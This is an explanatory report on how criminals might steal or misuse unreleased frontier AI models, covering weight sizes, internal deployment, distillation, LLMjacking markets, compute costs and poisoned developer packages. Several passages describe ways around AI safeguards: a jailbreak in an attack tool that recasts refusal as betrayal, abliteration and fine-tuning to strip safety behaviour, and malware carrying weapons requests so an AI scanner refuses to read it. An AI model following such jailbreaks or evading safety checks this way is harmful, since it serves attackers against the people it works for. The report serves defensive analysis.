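# Criminal Theft of Unreleased AI Models and Model Weights from Their Developers

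## What an unreleased model is and where its weights are kept

An unreleased AI model is one that its developer has trained or is still training but has not made available to the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, usually keep a new model internal for weeks or months before they sell access to it, and they show some models only to chosen partners. The weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model can do, are the part most worth stealing because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that criminals have taken the weights of an unreleased model from a frontier developer. The confirmed incidents involved source code, models belonging to a company's customers, and unauthorized use of an unreleased model.

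### Weights, checkpoints and file sizes

A language model is a fairly short program that works on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights over many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next fragment of text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are random too. During training, software compares each prediction with the text that actually came next, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and whatever else improved the predictions.

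The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights, and focused on them rather than other parts of an AI system because they embody all the costly ingredients that go into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief still needs enough computing power to run the model, and also needs its architecture, the arrangement of layers that a program must have to use the weights. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

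Developers save a model's weights many times during training, partly because a hardware failure could otherwise wipe out weeks of work. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Closed developers rarely disclose how many they keep, but open projects give some idea. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, includes 380 published checkpoints, 68 of them for the largest model. That model's final weights fill 758 gigabytes, so 68 copies of that size would take up roughly 52 terabytes. A checkpoint from early in training is worth little, but one from near the end may be nearly as good as the finished model, so a company that guards only the final file leaves other good copies unprotected.

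The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1 terabyte at 8 bits. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, so at 16 bits it should take up 750 gigabytes, which is about one per cent below its actual size. Storing each parameter less precisely (quantisation) shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. In practice, 8-bit files are slightly more than half the size of 16-bit files, since some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-30B at 56.9 gibibytes in 16-bit form and 29.0 in 8-bit form, and its Qwen3.6-27B at 51.8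 and 28.8.

Some developers store each parameter in as few as 4 bits. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the 4-bit weights at roughly 1.4 terabytes. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, shows that the company trained the model with the 4-bit format in mind, so the smaller file is the intended product rather than a degraded copy. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at any one step, but different steps use different ones, so a thief would need the whole file. It would fit on a single consumer drive, though running the model takes a server with many graphics processors.

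The same calculation is hard to do for the models thieves would most want, because leading closed developers rarely disclose how large their models are. DeepLearning.AI notes in *Behold Mythos!* that Anthropic has not published the parameter count or architecture of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In 2024, RAND used an outside estimate that put GPT-4 in the terabytes and expected later models to grow. A few terabytes is therefore a reasonable working estimate for a frontier model, though the actual size could be much smaller or larger.

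### From training to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented recent case of a model that stayed unreleased, and its history shows where copies of a model accumulate. During training, the current weights are held in the chips' memory, and checkpoints are saved to storage nearby. The engineers running the job, the machines' administrators and the training software can all access these copies. If the developer rents the machines, some of the cloud host's staff and systems also come close to having access. Safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks, are weakest at this stage because a half-trained model has no customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company took snapshots at various points in training and kept a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

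Helpful-only versions of a model exist because testers learn little about how much a model could help with a dangerous task if it refuses. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot in a trial of how far Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. Researchers also fine-tune models, training them a little further for some purpose, and every fine-tuned variant is another set of weights. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that some companies appear to let staff do this freely and that the variants are hard to track.

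Anthropic then held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour and, on 24 February 2026, made an early version available for widespread use by its own staff. According to Stix and colleagues, a developer may open an internal model to the whole company, perhaps including contractors, or only to selected teams or its leadership. Most of these people need to use the model but don't need to read the file containing its weights. RAND makes the same distinction when it argues that weights are easier to protect than architecture, because a developer can let people query the model through an interface without giving them copies of the weights.

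Delaney and colleagues observe that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, codebases, security controls and the weights themselves. How much access any particular AI agent has is mostly unknown outside the companies. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their account of weaker internal safeguards was partly speculative. The Mythos Preview documents have since confirmed one part of it, that versions without safeguards exist alongside the guarded one, but they do not establish that ordinary staff work with the unguarded versions.

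Outsiders test a model before it reaches customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, and the testers of the later Mythos 5.2 included the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most tests require only the ability to send prompts, so outside testing gives more people credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let someone into a system) but doesn't necessarily create more copies of the weights.

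On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It offered access to partners that maintain important software, under terms limiting them to cybersecurity work. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that about 150 organisations received the preview. Each had its own employees and security habits. Partners in such a programme ordinarily query a model on machines run by the developer or a cloud host. RAND also lists a riskier arrangement, on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model and the weights leave the developer's control.

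The public got a model of the same class on 9 June 2026, fifteen weeks after staff first had one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on one model: Fable 5 for everyone, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. If a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, an older model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days to help detect new kinds of attack, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic kept this division between products in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one.

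Much of what separates Fable from Mythos is software around the model, so a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the filters, account checks and monitoring. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, but Delaney and colleagues warn that a thief could remove them by fine-tuning.

The time between a model's first internal use and its release varies widely. OpenAI staff used GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch, and the company's Voice Engine, which imitates voices, was available internally for over a year. For GPT-5, the only documented period is the three weeks that outside testers had access. Some models may never be released. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal use and release to widen again if developers become reluctant to sell models that would speed up their competitors' research.

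Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model in internal use is probably no easier for an outside hacker to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. That seems right for the finished weights, since a public model has to run on many more machines. It is less convincing for checkpoints and research variants, which more people handle directly and which a developer may not watch as closely.

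### What else a thief could take

K2-Horizon's developers published nearly everything they used, which gives a fair idea of what a developer has besides the weights: 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs. A closed company keeps all of this secret.

Training code shows how a developer builds its models, and it could save a rival with its own chips months of experiments. A criminal gang without that computing power cannot turn the code into a model, so it would have to sell the code, threaten to publish it (data extortion), or search it for credentials and weaknesses that give further access to the developer's systems. RAND notes that the details of an architecture are compact enough for an engineer to memorize and take with them.

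Training data is bulky, and RAND considers it less exclusive than the weights because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. The valuable part is the data the developer commissioned or cleaned up itself. A thief who stole the complete set would still have to pay the full cost of training. A thief can also use the data for extortion without training a model, because the licensed material and personal information in it can embarrass the developer.

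Research notes are small files that record which ideas worked and which failed, so their most likely buyer is another developer. But a company whose model finds unknown software flaws will also have notes on flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and ordinary criminals could use those without any model.

Stolen credentials are valuable only for what they give access to. A key to a public model lets a thief get some free answers until the key's owner notices. An administrator's token for the training cluster might lead to the weights, so it may be worth more than all the code. It also loses its value fastest, because the developer can revoke it.

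### Four acts that news reports confuse

Headlines about a "stolen" model can refer to any of four acts, and they differ in what the perpetrator ends up holding.

| Act | What the perpetrator gets | What it takes | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The model itself, permanently | A break-in or a disloyal insider | Very little once the copy is out |
| Using a model without permission | Answers, while access lasts | A login, a partner's account or a gap in the access rules | Cut off the access |
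| LLMjacking | Answers or computing time at someone else's expense | A customer's key, or control of a customer's machines | Cancel the key, though the customer may still face the bill |
| Distillation | A different model that imitates some of the original's abilities | Large numbers of ordinary queries | Block accounts and degrade answers, but not undo the imitation |

LLMjacking is a form of unauthorised use, but it mainly harms the paying customer and usually involves a model that anyone could have bought access to. Unauthorised use of an unreleased model harms the developer, who held the model back to restrict its use. Resellers can also misrepresent which model they are selling. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Google's threat researchers investigated Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to offer a custom offensive AI, and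 found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts, but this would not have stopped someone who had Gemini's weights.

In distillation, an imitator sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need to break in. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which the NSA announced under a title accusing China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of interactions with American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports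 that the companies gained access through accounts, programming interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and used proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies asked developers to look for unusual patterns of use, to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share what they learn.

These are accusations by the US government, and the agencies acknowledge that distillation is also a common and legitimate technique. Distillation requires querying the model, so outsiders cannot distill a model that only staff can query unless someone first gains access to it by other means. In June, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling models including Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month.

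### Who the attackers are

Profit-seeking groups range from lone professionals who steal whatever is poorly guarded to large syndicates that choose a victim and keep pursuing it. RAND bases its five-step security scale on the attacker's resources and treats these two extremes as different problems. It groups the syndicates with insiders because it judges that defending against either costs about the same.

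Insiders are employees and contractors with legitimate access, so they don't have to break in as an outsider would. They may act from a grievance, for money or on principle. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Hobbyists act out of curiosity or for reputation and usually have few resources, but good tools have become cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device.

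States can spend far more than criminals and can pursue one target for years. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. This report is about profit-seeking groups, insiders and hobbyists, and includes states only for comparison. Real cases do not always fit one category. Delaney and colleagues warn that an insider may work with a criminal organisation or a foreign government, and an outsider who has taken over an employee's account looks like the employee to most security systems.

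## Why a criminal might attack the developer instead of using the released model

Criminals can already buy access to the best public models through stolen accounts, or download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and run it themselves. Breaking into a frontier developer is much harder than either. A thief might still want the unreleased weights because no provider monitors a private copy, the thief can retrain it, and it may be better than anything on sale. But underground prices for access are so low, and free models improve so quickly, that stealing the weights is probably worthwhile for only a few kinds of criminal.

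### What a private copy offers

The provider of a hosted model can log or refuse any request and close the account, whether the user has paid for access or stolen a key. Criminals work hard to get around these controls. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI model, and an attack tool connected to it and sent its full instructions. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes how the operators had included a jailbreak, text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. One part presented the reading of keys and configuration files as ordinary development work. Another cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, so that any refusal would count as betrayal. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and a refusal at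 any step could stall the attack. If the operators had the weights, they could train the model once to stop refusing and would no longer need the jailbreak.

Some criminals already know how to remove a model's safety behaviour. Bitsight, a company that monitors criminal forums, followed thousands of posts on 16 of them from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some members remove the safety behaviour themselves with a technique called abliteration. They use it on open-weight models because those are the weights they have. It would probably work on stolen weights too, and a thief who got a helpful-only version wouldn't need it.

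Retraining can also add abilities. A gang that specialises in attacking one kind of corporate software could train a model further on that software's code and on records of its own past break-ins, which no provider would knowingly allow.

A private copy also keeps the thief's plans from other criminals. Researchers at Okta, an identity security company, examined an underground service called Poison Claude that forwards its customers' requests to Anthropic's models. Every prompt passes through the seller's server, and The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports Okta's warning that such a seller could leak or sell them. This risk matters little to someone who wants cheap help with programming, but a gang planning an expensive intrusion would reveal its victim's name to the seller.

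### The gap between what exists and what is on sale

A public product can do much less than the model behind it. Anthropic's Fable, for example, has the same weights as Mythos but more restrictions. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, a blog post from the security company Hacktron, that Fable blocks anything related to security, so even defenders have to use other models.

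The safeguards seem to have worked against criminals as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of distillation, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This evidence is limited because Anthropic can list only the misuse it noticed, and Fable had been public for less than three months of the period. But if the safeguards hold this well, a criminal who wants Mythos's capabilities has few options besides getting into a restricted account or stealing the weights.

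We can partly measure how much more Mythos can do. A social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives scores on ExploitBench, a US government test of exploit-writing: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. The same post summarises a paper that compared 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The 13 firms then disclosed about 36 more software flaws each per month, on a base of 29. The gain shrank to about 40%, still a large effect, when they were compared with a fairer group of 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic had picked the 13 firms, so the model may not account for all of that gain. A criminal with the same model would keep the flaws secret and exploit them.

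The UK AI Security Institute has tested recent models with their safeguards off, roughly as a thief would use them. It told OpenAI models to take administrative control of Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Real companies may be harder to break into, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. But if models can go from failing every time to succeeding every time in one generation, a model a few months ahead of the public ones could be worth a great deal to a thief for those months.

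Developers may also hold dangerous results that a model has helped to produce. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued in early December 2026, says the companies had restricted access to their findings about cryptographic weaknesses. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and saw no immediate threat to the public. Officials were concerned enough to issue statements of their own. *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi, lists a joint statement by the White House's cyber office, the NSA and CISA, and another in which eight large technology companies and the government urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

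People without access to the withheld findings cannot judge how useful they would be to a criminal. Like notes on unfixed software flaws, the findings could be used without the model. A thief who took only the weights would have to use the model to find the same weaknesses again, perhaps without the researchers' help.

### Ways to make money from a stolen model

A thief could sell a stolen model, use it to commit other crimes, or demand money from its owner. Criminals have done some version of each with stolen AI assets, though no confirmed case involves the weights of a frontier developer's unreleased model.

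The closest observed crime is extortion with stolen models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) reports that in the second quarter of the year Mandiant, Google's incident response business, worked on several cases in which attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts and threatened to publish them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the victims were in the technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical, and media and entertainment sectors in North America and Europe.

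SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a healthcare organisation lost drug research and a proprietary model to a group that demanded payment for both. According to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, the group also took corporate data and AI research data. Another victim, a company that uses AI to generate media, lost its source code, prompts, model scripts, secrets and "skills" (packaged instructions for AI tools) in a single theft. News accounts omit the victims' names and the sums demanded.

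These were companies' own models, and probably much smaller than a frontier model, so we can't infer much from these cases about whether a gang could get past a frontier developer's defences. They do show that extortionists consider a model worth taking when they come across one. They also show why extortion suits ordinary criminals, who don't have to run the model, only store the file and prove they have it.

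Extortion gangs are also used to handling large amounts of data. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for pay-or-leak demands, who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider and staged it on a public website to force payment. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter is about one terabyte. The developer of a stolen model would have a strong reason to pay, since publication would permanently end its control of the model, but also a strong reason to refuse, because it could never confirm that the gang had deleted every copy. The gang would lose its leverage once it published the weights.

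Weights are harder to sell than they might seem, though criminals do sell other kinds of AI assets. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP, a group Google tracks as UNC6780, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other gangs. Hackers who stole source code from the French developer Mistral AI asked $25,000 for it, and OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) records their threat to leak it. That price is far below the cost of developing a model, but code without weights is also worth much less.

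Anyone who buys stolen weights can resell them, so the thief would have to charge a lot for the first copy and would need a buyer able to run the model. A rival AI developer could run it, but would take on serious legal risk, and it can get some of the same benefit through distillation without stealing the weights. Google reports that private companies around the world frequently try to clone its models this way, and one of these campaigns used more than 100 million prompts, according to ITmedia. Stolen weights would give a rival a head start on an unreleased model, but most rivals can wait for the release and distill it then.

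The evidence of criminals using stolen AI themselves involves stolen access, not stolen weights. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys while breaking into companies and, by Anthropic's account, used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. AI agents did nearly all the work in one affiliate's theft of more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which took about 34 hours. The models involved were on sale to anyone. The gangs best placed to break into an AI developer are therefore already doing well with public models, which counts against the idea that criminals are waiting for something stronger.

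### What stolen access costs

Criminals now routinely trade access to public models. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%. The best ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so the largest discount would cut that to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account.

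Other sellers charge by the token. Poison Claude charges 5–15% of the official price, depending on the model, and advertises that it uses free credits such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. The Hacker News reports that a configuration error exposed its user count of 881. On the forums that Bitsight watched, a reseller called CloseRouter charged $0.053 per million input tokens for the open-weight model GLM, compared with an official price of $1.12.

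Stolen keys make many of these prices possible. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, describes how criminals make money from them. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes two groups that divide the work. One group breaks into a company's cloud account, usually with a stolen credential, and looks for keys that give access to AI models. It may also turn on AI services that the company had switched off. The other group runs what Google calls an LLM mixer, a service that pools stolen access and resells it to subscribers.

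Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they shut the attackers out. A supplier to Jet Night, a mixer, made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night's customers pay around $60 a month for a supposedly unlimited plan. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks, an inference provider, linked the data thefts it suffered in October to the same wave of attacks.

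The victim's loss is far larger than the thief's income. If a reseller charged 5–15% of the official price, as Poison Claude does, a million dollars' worth of tokens would sell for $50,000 to $150,000. That is still a lot for a few hours' use of one key, and the thief can find the next key by scanning the internet. Nobody could attack frontier developers as often as criminals attack exposed AI systems. Techzine describes a campaign in December 2025 and January 2026 in which researchers' decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions against such systems, an average of 972 a day.

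Stolen access has drawbacks. Victims revoke keys, which is probably why Jet Night has announced several outages. A seller may advertise the best model and deliver a cheaper one. The provider's safeguards also stay in place, so the customer has to get around refusals. Fraudsters who want convincing messages in a foreign language can accept these drawbacks for $60 a month.

### How quickly free models catch up

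Criminals who can't tolerate safeguards have another cheap option, which is to run an open-weight model on a rented server. Bitsight found skilled forum members moving toward this option. It is unclear how much worse such a model is than the one a thief might steal.

Overall, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of around 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Its estimate used different data, on the length of task that a model can complete.

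The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where a criminal would probably care about it most. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4–7 months for two slightly older models, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up.

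These lags allow a rough estimate of how long a stolen model would stay ahead of the free ones. In the case of Mythos Preview, 105 days passed between wide internal use and the public release of a model of the same class. Suppose a thief had copied a model on the first day of such a period, and that open-weight models took the usual time to catch up after its release:

$$\text{lead} = \text{time from internal use to release} + \text{open-weight lag}$$

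The lead is 198 days, or about six and a half months, using Raschka's 93 days, and nine and a half to ten and a half months using Epoch AI's cybersecurity lag. These estimates assume that the lags stay constant, and they do not subtract the time the thief would need to get the model running. If the developer released the model after three weeks, the lead would end almost three months sooner.

For many crimes the lead hardly matters, because open-weight models are already good enough and rarely refuse requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested its successor, GLM-5.3, on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.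 The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The evaluation company Vals tested DeepSeek's open-weight model and a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme on two simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax, GPT-6 Sol met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's model met 73%. An attempt cost $17–46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2–3 with DeepSeek's model. The performance gap was wider on the harder network, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another. GPT-6 Sol met 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's model met 21.

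Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. That is right for attacks like those Lee tested, where someone else has already found the flaw, but it goes too far for the strongest models. The Vals results suggest that the restricted model keeps an advantage on long and difficult intrusions, and in the Zero Energy test a model one generation back made no progress. A criminal who attacks well-defended companies might pay for that advantage, but one who relies on old, unpatched flaws has little use for it.

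### What running the model would cost

A thief who wants to use the weights also needs a computer with enough memory to hold them. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a specialised chip for running AI models), has 141 gigabytes of memory. The practical minimum is eight H200s, because seven have only 987 gigabytes. Eight have 1,128, which leaves 128 for the text the model is working on and the rest of the software.

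Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, running the server all month (730 hours) costs:

$$8 \times 730 \times 3 = 17{,}520 \text{ dollars}$$

| Option | Cost per month | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Resold top subscription at the largest discount | $6 | In place |
| Jet Night's "unlimited" plan | About $60 | In place |
| Top subscription at the official price | Up to $200 | In place |
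| Rented server for a stolen trillion-parameter model | About $17,500 (at the assumed rate) | Removable |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed rental price, which would have to fall to about one cent per accelerator-hour before the server cost as little as Jet Night's plan. Real frontier models may also need more than one server. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter open model, needs at least eight of Nvidia's much larger GB300 chips, and several such machines to serve many users. Mozilla's configuration for it lists 64 or more accelerators. An unreleased model might also have an unfamiliar architecture, so the thief might have to write the software to run it.

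Open-weight models that match the frontier need hardware similar to what a stolen frontier model would need, so someone who already runs Kimi K3 could run the stolen model at about the same cost. Criminals with less hardware have to use weaker models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

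A group could afford the monthly price more easily than an individual, because a server can answer many users at once. At $60 each, 292 subscribers would cover the $17,520, and Poison Claude has about three times that many users. A thief could therefore run the stolen model as a service, if one server could keep up with the demand. But competitors who use stolen keys pay nothing for computing and can always undercut the thief. The service would also have to advertise, which would draw the attention of researchers like Okta's and eventually of the model's developer.

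A thief could also hijack the hardware. SiliconANGLE reports that in April an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense, and that Google suspects UNC6508, an alleged Chinese espionage group, of running open-weight models inside other organisations' cloud accounts. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, thinks now is an especially good time for such intrusions, because companies are still working out how much AI they will use and may not notice the extra load (LB.ua). Hijacking servers would cut the rent to almost nothing, but their owner might find the stolen weights, and would notice a $17,500 bill more easily than a few extra queries.

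### Which criminals would gain

Most criminals would not attack the developer. Someone who writes scam messages or fake profiles can buy stolen access to a model for less than the price of a restaurant meal, and an LLMjacking crew already gets its computing free. Less skilled hackers who want a model without refusals can download one, and they would gain little from a better model compared with the cost of running it. A hobbyist might steal weights for the reputation, but would struggle to do anything with them except publish them.

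Data extortion gangs could gain the most with the least effort. They don't need accelerators, and the three- or six-month lag matters to them only because it shortens the time they have to collect. They have already made extortion demands over smaller companies' models. But they would do nearly as well with source code, customer data or unpublished research, which take up less space and may be easier to reach, so the weights are one attractive target in a break-in but probably not the reason for it.

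A few skilled groups might want to use the model itself, if they attack targets that public and open-weight models can't breach and earn enough from each success to pay for servers and specialists. These could include ransomware syndicates that go after large companies and brokers who sell unknown software flaws. They would be competing with the developer's chosen partners, who use the same model to find and fix the same flaws, and the thieves' advantage would fade over six to ten months.

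A thief who already has a buyer could also profit. The most plausible buyer is a state or an AI company that has the hardware and wants to study how the model works. The argument against stealing weights is almost entirely that breaking in is much harder than buying a $60 subscription, but an employee with legitimate access to the files doesn't need to break in.

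## Break-ins through poisoned developer software

Engineers at AI companies routinely install other people's software, so an attacker can get inside by altering that software instead of attacking the company directly. In May 2026, criminals reached two AI developers through one such supply-chain attack. They took credentials from some of OpenAI's code repositories. They also got into repositories at Mistral AI and offered what they said were the contents for sale. Neither company has reported losing any model weights, and no public evidence suggests that the attackers got them.

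### From a trusted package to a company's code

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages usually depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in dozens more that the programmer never chose. Engineers install packages on their own machines, and build systems, the automated servers that assemble and test a company's programs, install them too.

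An attacker usually poisons a package by stealing the credential its maintainers use to publish it, then releasing a new version that works as before but also runs hidden code. In March 2026 this happened to LiteLLM, a package that lets programs switch between models from different AI companies. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. The hidden code ran as soon as a program loaded LiteLLM and, in the second of two malicious versions, whenever Python started, even if nothing was using LiteLLM.

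Code like this collects the credentials stored on the machine, including cloud keys, server logins and tokens for code hosting services such as GitHub, and sends them to the attacker. An engineer's GitHub token lets the attacker download every repository (a code project with its full history) that the engineer can open. Companies try to keep passwords and keys out of their repositories but often fail, so the stolen code may contain credentials for other systems.

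If the engineer also publishes packages, the attacker can poison those too and reach new victims. Researchers at the security company Endor Labs think this is how the attackers got from LiteLLM to Telnyx, a package for AI voice agents. According to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026), Telnyx's publishing token was probably on a machine that had installed LiteLLM, and the attackers used it three days later.

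CloudSEK, another security company, warns in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* that a poisoned package can be taken down in minutes, but the credentials it copied can keep working for weeks or months.

### Why AI companies are exposed

AI companies depend on a lot of new open-source software that connects models to other programs, and this software often handles valuable keys. LiteLLM is an obvious target because it needs a key for every AI provider it connects to. Google judged in May that frontier models were still highly resistant to direct attack, but that the libraries and connectors around them were much easier to compromise.

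The industry's speed makes this worse. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's threat researchers think programmers probably check outside packages less carefully because AI assistants have made them so fast. Teams that always install the newest version of a package are also the first to install a poisoned version.

Coding assistants, AI programs that write and run code on an engineer's machine, add a newer risk. They download repositories and install packages with the engineer's permissions, and the engineer may not check each step. According to SiliconANGLE, attackers have injected malicious code into repositories that these assistants copy, and have published altered versions of the connectors that let a model use outside tools. The attackers' credential stealer also hides files in the assistants' folders. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* explains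 that the malware therefore restarts whenever someone opens the coding tool, even after the engineer removes the infected package.

Some malware samples exploited the safety training in AI models. SiliconANGLE describes malware that contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that a security scanner based on a language model would refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code below.

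These weaknesses explain the attack on LiteLLM better than the one that reached OpenAI and Mistral. The latter began with TanStack, a collection of tools for building web interfaces that has no particular connection to AI, and most of the other victims were not AI developers. A developer could therefore vet all its AI software carefully and still let an attacker in through the code for a website.

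### TeamPCP's campaign in 2026

Researchers attribute both attacks to TeamPCP, the group that sells stolen AI credentials to other gangs. The group used to break into badly configured servers to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. *TeamPCP’s attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (Help Net Security, 2026) dates the group's emergence to 2024. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Oligo have since linked it to cryptocurrency-mining infrastructure from 2020.

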